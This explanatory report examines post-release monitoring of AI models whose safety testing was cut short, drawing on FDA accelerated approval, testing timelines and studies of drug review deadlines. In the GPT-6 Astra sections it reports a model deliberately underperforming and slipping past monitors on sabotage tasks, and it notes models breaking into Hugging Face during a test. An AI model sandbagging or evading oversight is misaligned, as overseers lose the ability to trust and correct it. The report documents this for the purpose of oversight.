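# Monitoring AI models after release when safety testing was cut short

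## Early release of drugs and of AI models

Monitoring an AI model after release means finding out what the model does wrong, how often and how badly, once the public is using it. Some monitoring is always needed, because no test before release covers everything that millions of users will try. It matters more when testing was short, because more questions are left to answer while the model is in use. Developers, the companies that train and release models, sometimes give outside testers only a few days with a new one. "Compressed testing" means safety testing before release that had much less time, access or scope than the developer's own past practice or a published standard.

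Early release with continued testing has a longer history in medicine than in AI. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell certain drugs for serious diseases before anyone has confirmed that the drugs help patients. In return, the companies must keep testing the drugs, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

### How a drug normally reaches the market

A company tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the FDA to test it in people. The agency has 30 days to review the application and can put the trial on hold if volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Human testing has three phases, which the FDA's patient guide *Step 3* describes. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers use it to learn how much of the drug the body tolerates. Phase 2 takes up to two years and involves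 several hundred patients. It adds safety data and helps the company design the next trial, but it is too small to show whether the drug works. Phase 3, which has to show that, involves 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years and supplies most of the safety data available when the drug goes on sale. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second and 25–30% of those pass the third, so only six or seven in every hundred that enter human trials pass all three.

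The company then sends its results to the FDA in a very large dossier. Review takes another six months to a year, according to MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, and the company may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

That veto resulted from a disaster described in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show evidence of safety before sale, and amendments in 1962 added trials of effectiveness.

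### What accelerated approval changes

Full drug trials take years, and people with AIDS in the 1980s were dying too quickly to wait for them. In 1988 the advocacy group ACT UP organised a protest to demand that the FDA drop placebo groups from AIDS drug trials and speed up access to promising drugs. A week later, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the agency announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses based on Phase 2 results. In 1992 it went further and created accelerated approval, which relies on surrogate endpoints.

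A clinical endpoint is the outcome that patients care about: how they feel, how they function, or whether they survive. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement used in its place. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, stress that a surrogate must predict how the clinical endpoint will change after treatment, not just correlate with it. For ordinary approval, the FDA accepts surrogates supported by a body of research, such as lower LDL cholesterol as a sign of fewer heart attacks and strokes. For accelerated approval, it accepts weaker surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

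Cancer drugs are the usual example of accelerated approval. A small trial can show fairly quickly that a drug shrinks tumours, but to show that patients live longer, researchers must follow more of them for longer. Merck estimates that accelerated approval got its immunotherapy pembrolizumab (Keytruda) to patients about three years sooner. After accelerated approval, a company must still complete the slower study, called a confirmatory trial, to show that the drug really benefits patients. If the trial succeeds, the approval becomes an ordinary one.

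The FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) describes the duties a company takes on when it sells a drug early. The FDA must specify the conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day of approval, and these may include a target date for completion. The drug's label must state what remains uncertain about its benefit. The company reports on the trial's progress about every 180 days, and the agency publishes what the company reports. The agency can use a fast procedure to withdraw the approval if the company is slow to carry out the trial or the trial fails. Congress strengthened these powers in 2022, partly because companies were finishing many of the trials late, and the FDA can now require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug.

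Critics of the 1992 rule feared it would fill the market with drugs that did not work. The FDA replied that the rule covered only serious illnesses and drugs that improved on existing treatment, and that a surrogate needed real evidence behind it. The record since then partly supports both sides. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. They also describe Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved by this route in 2021 on evidence so doubtful that three of its own advisers resigned.

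### Why rare harms appear only after sale

Even a full set of trials gives little evidence about rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000, and 3,000 people take it before approval. The chance that none of them gets liver failure from the drug is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. If a million patients take the drug after approval, about a hundred will get liver failure from it.

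Smaller trials can miss more common harms too. In a trial of 300 people, a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 also goes unseen 74% of the time. Accelerated approval often relies on smaller or shorter trials, so the FDA warns that less may be known at that point about rare or delayed harms. One case of liver failure in a trial would also be weak evidence that the drug caused it, since people who never took the drug get liver failure too.

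So the search for harms continues after a drug goes on sale. Pharmacovigilance is the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines already in use. These reports describe adverse events, which are harms that occur during use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the regulator's other tools: factory inspections, studies of medical databases and further trials, often called Phase 4. The regulator can respond by adding a warning to the label or, at the extreme, removing the drug from the market.

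### How an AI model reaches the public

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights, at first so that the model predicts text well and later so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, and testers may examine a different checkpoint from the one the developer releases.

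The developer's own staff test the model first. They measure whether it could help with, for example, a cyber-attack or a biological weapon, and they try to provoke it into breaking its rules, which is known as red-teaming. Some developers also let in outside evaluators. METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. What testers find can stop a launch. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions. More often the launch goes ahead, and the developer writes and publishes a system card, which describes the model, the tests and their results. The card resembles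 the drug company's dossier in content, but no agency has to accept it before the model goes on sale.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes several ways a model can reach the public. The developer may run the model and offer it through its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Other companies, called deployers, build the model into their own products through an interface for programmers (an API), as the language-learning company Duolingo did with GPT-4. A third company may run the model, as Microsoft does for the French developer Mistral. The developer may also publish the model's weights for download, which makes them open weights, and it cannot take them back afterward.

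After releasing a model, the developer may still retrain it, change the standing instructions that accompany each request, or tighten the filters around it. These changes can be large. In summer 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable went offline for weeks over safety concerns. According to the Cato Institute, it came back with new guardrails that limited its abilities and handed more requests to weaker models.

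### Where the comparison breaks down

Accelerated approval mainly leaves a drug's benefit uncertain, and it is meant for patients with a grave illness and few other treatments. A rushed model launch instead leaves the model's safety uncertain, and most of its users already have another model to turn to. The drug precedent is therefore a poor justification for launching early, but a better guide to a company's obligations after it has done so.

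A drug also stays the same after release. The molecule in the pharmacy is the one tested in the trials, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that with AI models it is hard even to define a new product. A deployer can train the model further on its own data or connect it to new tools. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that abilities can grow without any retraining, when a user lets a model reason for longer, draws many answers from it and keeps the best, or gives it a lasting memory. A good test result from March may therefore be weak evidence about the product in June, and ten incident reports may concern ten different set-ups.

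A drug's side effects fall almost entirely on the person who takes it, but an AI model can also hurt people who have never used one. Stein and colleagues mention job applicants whom a screening system may mark down because of their names, and citizens whose data criminals steal with an AI's help. Such people often don't know that a model was involved, so they will not report it. Rates of harm are also hard to calculate. A regulator can compare cases of liver failure with the number of patients who took a drug, but no one knows how many people are exposed to a model's misuse.

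Some users want a model to cause harm. They try different wordings until a safeguard fails, and they may publish the method. People misuse medicines too, but one person's discovery of a new way to misuse a drug does not make it more dangerous for everyone who takes it. Once a method for bypassing a model's safeguards is published, the model's rate of harm can jump overnight with no change to the model, so the failure rate in testing is a poor forecast of the rate in use.

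An AI developer that runs its own model can monitor it more directly than a drug maker can monitor a drug. The drug maker waits for reports from doctors and patients, while the developer receives every request and answer and can search them for problems, within the limits set by users' privacy. The developer sees less when another company runs the model, and almost nothing when people run open weights on private hardware. Even a developer that runs its own model sees only the conversations. It may learn from its logs that the model gave bad advice about a dose, but not whether anyone followed the advice.

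### Who wants an FDA for AI, and who doubts it

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, proposed an FDA-like regime for AI to Congress in 2023. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of some form of approval before release. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, endorsed an FDA-like regime in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). According to IT之家, he argued that a drug company must convince the FDA before it sells anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI deserves at least as much scrutiny.

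Other supporters care more about incentives. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a drug company has a strong motive to comply because it can't sell a drug without approval, while a rich technology firm can treat fines as a routine expense.

The US government came close to vetting new AI models like drugs in 2026, then backed away. In May the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that new models should be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A draft order gave officials 90 days to review each model. President Trump pulled it hours before the signing, after his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that it would slow innovation, eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports. The order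 he signed on 2 June lets developers volunteer their most capable models for 30 days of government tests, according to MediaPost's *Trump Order Gives White House Early Look At AI Models*. It does not compel them to share information about those models, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes.

Sacks's objection is about speed, whereas the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to giving an agency the power to decide which models may launch. It argues that such an agency will drift towards serving the largest firms or punishing the government's enemies, and that nobody will know the rules in advance. Its main example is the Fable episode, in which the White House used export controls to force a model off the market without publishing its evidence. But Cato concedes in the same article that a formal process like the FDA's, with technical grounds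 and due process, would be more predictable than that. The episode is therefore at least as much evidence against improvised vetting as against an FDA for AI.

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, take a position between the two camps. Carpenter also wrote a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as a required test combined with a veto, so the regulator makes the firm run the tests and uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. The test and the veto strengthen each other. Firms test more because the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and they behave well after a drug goes on sale because they will later seek approval for another.

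Carpenter and Ezell argue that the arrangement works only under conditions that drugs happen to meet. The product is definite, its maker is known, the regulator can see that a test took place, and it is hard to sell a medicine in secret. Most importantly, regulators know what to look for. Decades of research on how drugs damage the liver, for example, have produced standard measurements and usable probabilities. The worst harms from AI have no established indicators, and red-teaming mostly finds problems that the testers thought to test for. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They add that a model may behave better in a test than in use. They see the two greatest obstacles as the lack of ways to measure the risks and the difficulty of enforcing the rules. Enforcement has become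 a little easier for the largest models, because training them takes so much computing power that outsiders might detect it, but not for the many firms that modify a model after training.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet, and they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules what a heavier system would need. California, New York and Illinois have already passed lighter rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys. Drug law developed in the same order. The federal act of 1906 let the government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, and the government gained a general veto over new drugs a generation later. This precedent suggests that lawmakers can impose duties after release without first settling whether to require approval before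 it. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that the gradual approach depends on learning from harms as they occur, and the most severe harm from an AI model might be hard to recover from.

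## Recording how far testing was cut and what was left out

A developer owes extra monitoring after a launch only if it cut testing short beforehand, so someone has to establish that it did by comparing its testing with its own past practice or a published standard. The comparison covers how many working days outside evaluators had, whether they tested the version that the public received, how heavily they could use it, which risks nobody tested, and whether any evaluator declined to give a verdict. Much of the evidence is public, but it is scattered across system cards, evaluators' reports and, in one case, court papers.

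### Working days of outside access

The European Union has published the clearest standard for how long testing should take. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, describes "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

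*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes both standards and lists the access times that developers and evaluators have made public. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it, so it may contain errors, though most entries rest on a direct quotation from a system card or an evaluator's report. The table below draws on that list, except for the two September 2026 entries, which come from TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The last column counts weekdays, excluding US public holidays.

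| Release | Outside evaluator | Access before release | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | about 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | about 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work; access from 10 July | 15 to 20 |
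| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | from 22 September, a week before launch | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
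| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | none | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | some; TNW gives no length | unknown |

No entry definitely reaches 20 days. GPT-5 comes closest. METR received it on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released it on 7 August, which makes exactly 20 working days if METR kept its access until the day before the launch. miclchen could not tell from public information whether it did, and METR spent only about three weeks on the evaluation. A short window does not necessarily breach the Code, because the first four launches in the table came before the EU published it and the word "most" allows exceptions. Many developers publish no access times, so the table may not represent the industry.

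Comparing developers with their own past is harder. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 launch, and outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before its May 2024 launch. The windows in the table are much shorter. But probing early versions for weaknesses is different work from measuring a nearly finished model, and METR's entries since 2025 go up and down. The UK institute's access to Anthropic's models is better evidence of a decline, since it fell from about six working days for Opus 4.5 to three for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1.

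That decline has exceptions. The UK institute ran cyber-attack tests on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. TNW relays a Financial Times report that described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model a company had kept from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access and has not publicly explained the difference. METR also tested the underlying model for its ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic says the findings agreed with its own low estimate of that risk. A zero recorded for one evaluator therefore does not mean that no outsider tested the model.

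Testers have also told journalists that testing time has been cut. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for safety tests that had once taken months. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. These accounts support the general trend, but they are too vague to show that any particular launch was rushed.

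### Time for the developer's own tests

Developers usually don't disclose how much time their own staff had for testing. One of the most detailed public accounts comes from a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May, a day before a Google event. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet the new date, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

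The family's lawyers attribute the one-week figure to "reports". They also quote an OpenAI employee as saying "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Its lawyers told the court that the chatbot had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get past its warnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had not addressed the claim that it rushed GPT-4o to market, Asianet Newsable reports.

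The Raines' suit is now one of several about ChatGPT that a San Francisco court is handling together under a coordination order, *Order Re* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes them as cases arising from GPT-4o. The one-week claim remains an allegation. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026.

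The statement that "GPT-4o had one week of testing" is too loose to base duties on. According to OpenAI, outside red-teamers worked on the model from early March 2024 until late June, starting ten weeks before the launch and continuing for more than a month after it. This does not refute the Raines, who complain mainly about the company's internal evaluations. A useful record would give separate dates for each set of tests and identify the version tested.

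### Which version the testers had, and how much they could use it

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers keep changing a model in the last weeks before release, often to fix problems that testers have found. A difference between the tested and released versions can therefore be an improvement, but someone still has to test the fix.

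OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, and that its own red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute could not properly test the final set-up. The fix was therefore not independently confirmed, and the institute's earlier work told the public little about whether it held.

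Usage limits can reduce the amount of testing even when the number of days stays the same. Outside evaluators often share one connection to the model, and Axios found that they quickly reach its cap on requests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. A tester who can make 3,000 runs has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a cap of 300 runs, the chance falls to 26%, however many days the tester has.

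Safeguards can also limit testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that several organisations could not fully evaluate the public version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters refused some test questions and passed others to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their confidential questions because Anthropic would keep everything they typed for 30 days. An evaluator with only an ordinary account may therefore be unable to finish the testing after launch.

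### Risks that nobody tested

Even a long testing period can leave large gaps. In its report on GPT-5, the model with the longest documented access, METR said it had not assessed the model's alignment (whether its goals match what people intend), its usefulness for making weapons, or its powers of persuasion. Other testers may cover these risks, but a reader has to compare several reports to find a risk that all of them left out.

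Testers can also list a risk as covered when their method misses how people use the product. The Raines point to figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o had scored 100% for safely handling requests for self-harm instructions in single questions, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The two tests used different material, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, which is how many people use ChatGPT.

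Some gaps lie between what a developer promised to assess and what it reported. Since January 2026 a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May, covers four risks:

- cyber-attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people, for example to interfere in an election
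- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

OpenAI defined three tiers of severity for each risk except manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and the models' system cards had no section on any of the four risks. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit the regulations. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The group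 made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's own rules were ambiguous about when that model needed extra safeguards.

OpenAI can partly defend not publishing a tier by pointing to the wording of its framework. It commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing "details" of its assessments at launch, but does not explicitly promise to publish the tier. This defence is weaker for loss of control, because OpenAI lists that among the risks whose severity and probability it already estimates.

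OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Under the framework, one mark of the second tier is that a model can "reliably" evade detection by a variety of methods. OpenAI does not state in the card whether it thinks Astra belongs in that tier. The strongest form of the complaint is therefore that OpenAI published evidence without the judgement it had promised.

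### When an evaluator declines to give a verdict

Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic reported in its system card that Apollo expected developing the experiments it needed to take significant time, and that it gave no formal assessment.

That is better evidence of a rushed launch than a count of days, because a specialist with access to the model judged the time too short to answer the question. Apollo reached no conclusion either way about whether Opus 4.6 was deceptive. A developer should therefore list the question as open and, if it counts Apollo among the groups that tested the model, explain what happened.

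Evaluators probably refuse to give a verdict less often than they should. Companies give access voluntarily, and the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who publicly refuses may worry about losing access to the next model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that evaluators such as Apollo and METR lack the time and access for rigorous tests, which suggests that some of the verdicts they do give are based on limited evidence.

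### Why days are a crude measure

Calendar days are a poor measure of testing effort. miclchen warns that access seven days before a launch does not imply seven days of testing. Team size also matters. Microsoft had more than 70 experts probing GPT-5 over several weeks, though it is OpenAI's largest investor and so not really an independent tester. A team that size could do more in three days than two people could in a month. Evaluators also reuse their tools, so a company's second model should take less time to test than its first.

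Counting testing days only from shortly before launch also misses testers' earlier access to a developer's models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and early safeguards. Three working days with Opus 4.6 may have followed months of work on Anthropic's other models.

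Staff hours and the number of test runs would measure effort better than days do, and developers and evaluators could publish both. Until they do, outsiders can use the number of days, which they can check against two dates. Days work best for comparing the same evaluator's access to successive models from the same company, since the team and its methods change less.

### Testing during training

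Another objection is that the weeks before a public launch are the wrong time to test. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists, that employees can misuse it, and that the model may pursue unwanted goals while the company uses it internally. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before they let their own staff use a model widely, and to forecast those abilities before training.

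The case for assessing models during training grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo proposes that outsiders assess training runs by examining a developer's confidential material and publishing only their conclusion. It concedes that developers know far more about their training runs than outsiders could learn, but argues that outsiders can pool expertise on deception across several companies. The UK AI Security Institute describes testing at intervals, for example when a model in training beats the previous best, and again after release if the developer adds new tools.

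METR calls testing before release likely necessary but insufficient. Early results go out of date as training continues, but if evaluators had followed a model for months, three days of final testing might be enough to check the last changes. A developer that defends a short final test on these grounds should publish the dates of the first outside test and of the first wide use by its own staff.

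### A one-page record for GPT-6 Astra

The entries for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, illustrate what such a record might contain. They come from OpenAI's system card and framework, and from Forlini and TNW. OpenAI would need to add a date for closing each gap and state whether any evaluator declined to give a verdict.

| Subject | Known | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release. | TNW's account gives neither the number of working days nor any limits on use. |
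| Version | On 22 September OpenAI corrected health scores that came from a faulty set-up. On 29 September it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. | How far the launch results apply to always-on agents |
| Cyber-attacks | OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "Critical", and strengthened its safeguards. | The main jailbreak scores cover the model alone, without the filters that protect the public version. |
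| Loss of control | In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. | OpenAI has published no risk tier. |
| Evading monitors | Astra can sometimes do it when told to. | Whether it would do so without being told |
| Behaviour outside tests | OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not prove reliability in every setting. | How Astra behaves when it does not suspect a test |
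| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than tests before it. | OpenAI has published no risk tier. |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. | What government experts with clearance would find |

OpenAI could fill the loss-of-control gap soonest, because it has already run many of the relevant tests and mainly still has to judge the results. The manipulation gap will take longest to fill. OpenAI is relying on what it sees after release to assess manipulation, so the quality of its monitoring matters most there.

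## Whether shorter review leads to more harm after release

The case for watching a rushed AI model more closely depends on the assumption that hurried checks let more faults through. Researchers have tested this assumption for drugs, using the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under this law, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications. In return the agency, which had no deadlines before, aims to decide within six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others.

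### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known study in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. Carpenter, the lead author, later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Ezell. The three researchers found that approvals clustered in the last weeks before the deadline once the law took effect, and they asked whether drugs approved in those weeks caused more problems later.

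One study compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. The late approvals had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning (the FDA's most serious kind), and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer dropped at least one dosage form, such as a particular tablet strength. Dropped dosage forms are the weakest of these measures, since companies also drop products that sell badly. Withdrawals are a better measure but very rare, so the 95% confidence interval for the 5.5 figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

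The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed "four or five" black-box warnings, but he replied that the FDA's own records were missing many too, and he published his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the original study, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a black-box warning or a withdrawal), compared with 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. The correction lowered the apparent risk for drugs approved near a deadline from almost five times that of the others to three times.

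Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 had proved harmless and four more drugs in the other group had proved to have problems, the rates would have been 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. A dispute over a handful of warnings therefore mattered a great deal, and it was never fully settled. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues published a reanalysis that challenged the result, and so did another group in 2017.

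In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with a longer run of drugs and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more problems after approvals made close to the deadline. As an explanation, they suggested, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that a looming deadline cuts short the final stage of review, when the agency works out what the label should warn about and how doctors should manage the risks. If so, a drug that deserved approval may still cause harm because its instructions are poor.

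Deadline studies have a weakness that more data cannot fix, because reviewers may take longest over the most worrying drugs. Drugs approved near the deadline would then cause more harm however carefully they were reviewed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids much of this problem by looking at when in the calendar year drugs are approved. Regulators approve 15% of the year's drugs in December in the United States and 21% in a group of European and Asian countries, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also jump in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia. It is hard to think of a medical reason for this pattern, and it is more likely that officials want to finish pending work before a break.

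The drugs approved in these rushes later had more reported adverse events, including hospitalisations and deaths. The excess was larger in Decembers that followed a slow year, when officials had more catching up to do. Cohen and his colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more novel or complex, or that companies timed their applications to get a lax review. They estimate, very roughly, that the rushes lead to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. One flaw in their data is that popular drugs collect more reports simply because more people take them. They also concede that they could not measure the benefits of earlier access. If regulators are normally too cautious, some rushing might do more good than harm.

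### Drugs that took a faster route

Other researchers have compared the FDA's faster routes with its ordinary one. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs the agency approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted a safety event whenever a drug was withdrawn, gained a black-box warning or prompted a public safety notice from the FDA. Almost a third of the drugs had at least one. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) lists the 123 events as 61 black-box warnings, 59 notices and three withdrawals, over a median of 11.7 years.

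Mostaghim (2017), in *Safety related label changes for new drugs after approval in the US*, matched 96 drugs approved through fast routes with similar drugs approved the ordinary way and counted changes to the safety section of the label. According to CSPI (2026), an American consumer group, the fast-route drugs averaged 0.94 changes a year, 38% more than the comparison drugs. Liu and Zhu, in *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, studied approvals from 2007 to 2017. They looked separately at "breakthrough" drugs, which get extra help from the FDA during development because early results suggest a large improvement, and at "orphan" drugs, which treat rare diseases.

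| Study | Group of drugs | What was counted | Rate relative to comparison drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | Accelerated approval | Safety events | 2.20 |
| Downing and colleagues | Approved near a deadline | Safety events | 1.90 |
| Downing and colleagues | Reviewed in under 200 days | Safety events | 0.46 |
| Mostaghim | Any fast route | Safety changes to the label | 1.38 |
| Liu and Zhu | Breakthrough | First safety event | 1.83 |
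| Liu and Zhu | Accelerated approval and orphan | First safety event | 2.84 |
| Liu and Zhu | Three or more fast programmes | First serious event | 4.16 |

Most of these figures support the premise that shorter review leads to more harm. The exception is that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest (a ratio of 0.46). Reviewers probably finish early when the evidence is clear and use all their time when it isn't. If so, review time is a poor guide to risk unless one also knows how hard the case was, and the same must be true of AI testing.

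Some findings conflict directly. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* reports an analysis that linked accelerated approval, but not the other fast routes, to more safety changes. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) presents research on the breakthrough route as a sign that regulators can save time without losing safety, but Liu and Zhu found a higher risk for that route. The findings on accelerated approval are the most consistent across these studies, and it is also the route that changes what evidence a company must have.

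Comparing whole eras gives weaker evidence. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law gained a black-box warning or left the market within 16 years, against 21.2 of every 100 before it. Frank and colleagues said they could not establish the cause. The think tank NCPA objected to combining the two outcomes, because a withdrawal suggests that the FDA should never have approved the drug, while a warning means that the drug is worth keeping if doctors use it with care. The objection is fair and also applies to Carpenter's combined figures, but withdrawals are too rare to study alone. The Hospitalist reports 32 among the 748 drugs in Frank's sample, which the FDA approved over 35 years.

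### Other reasons for the extra harm

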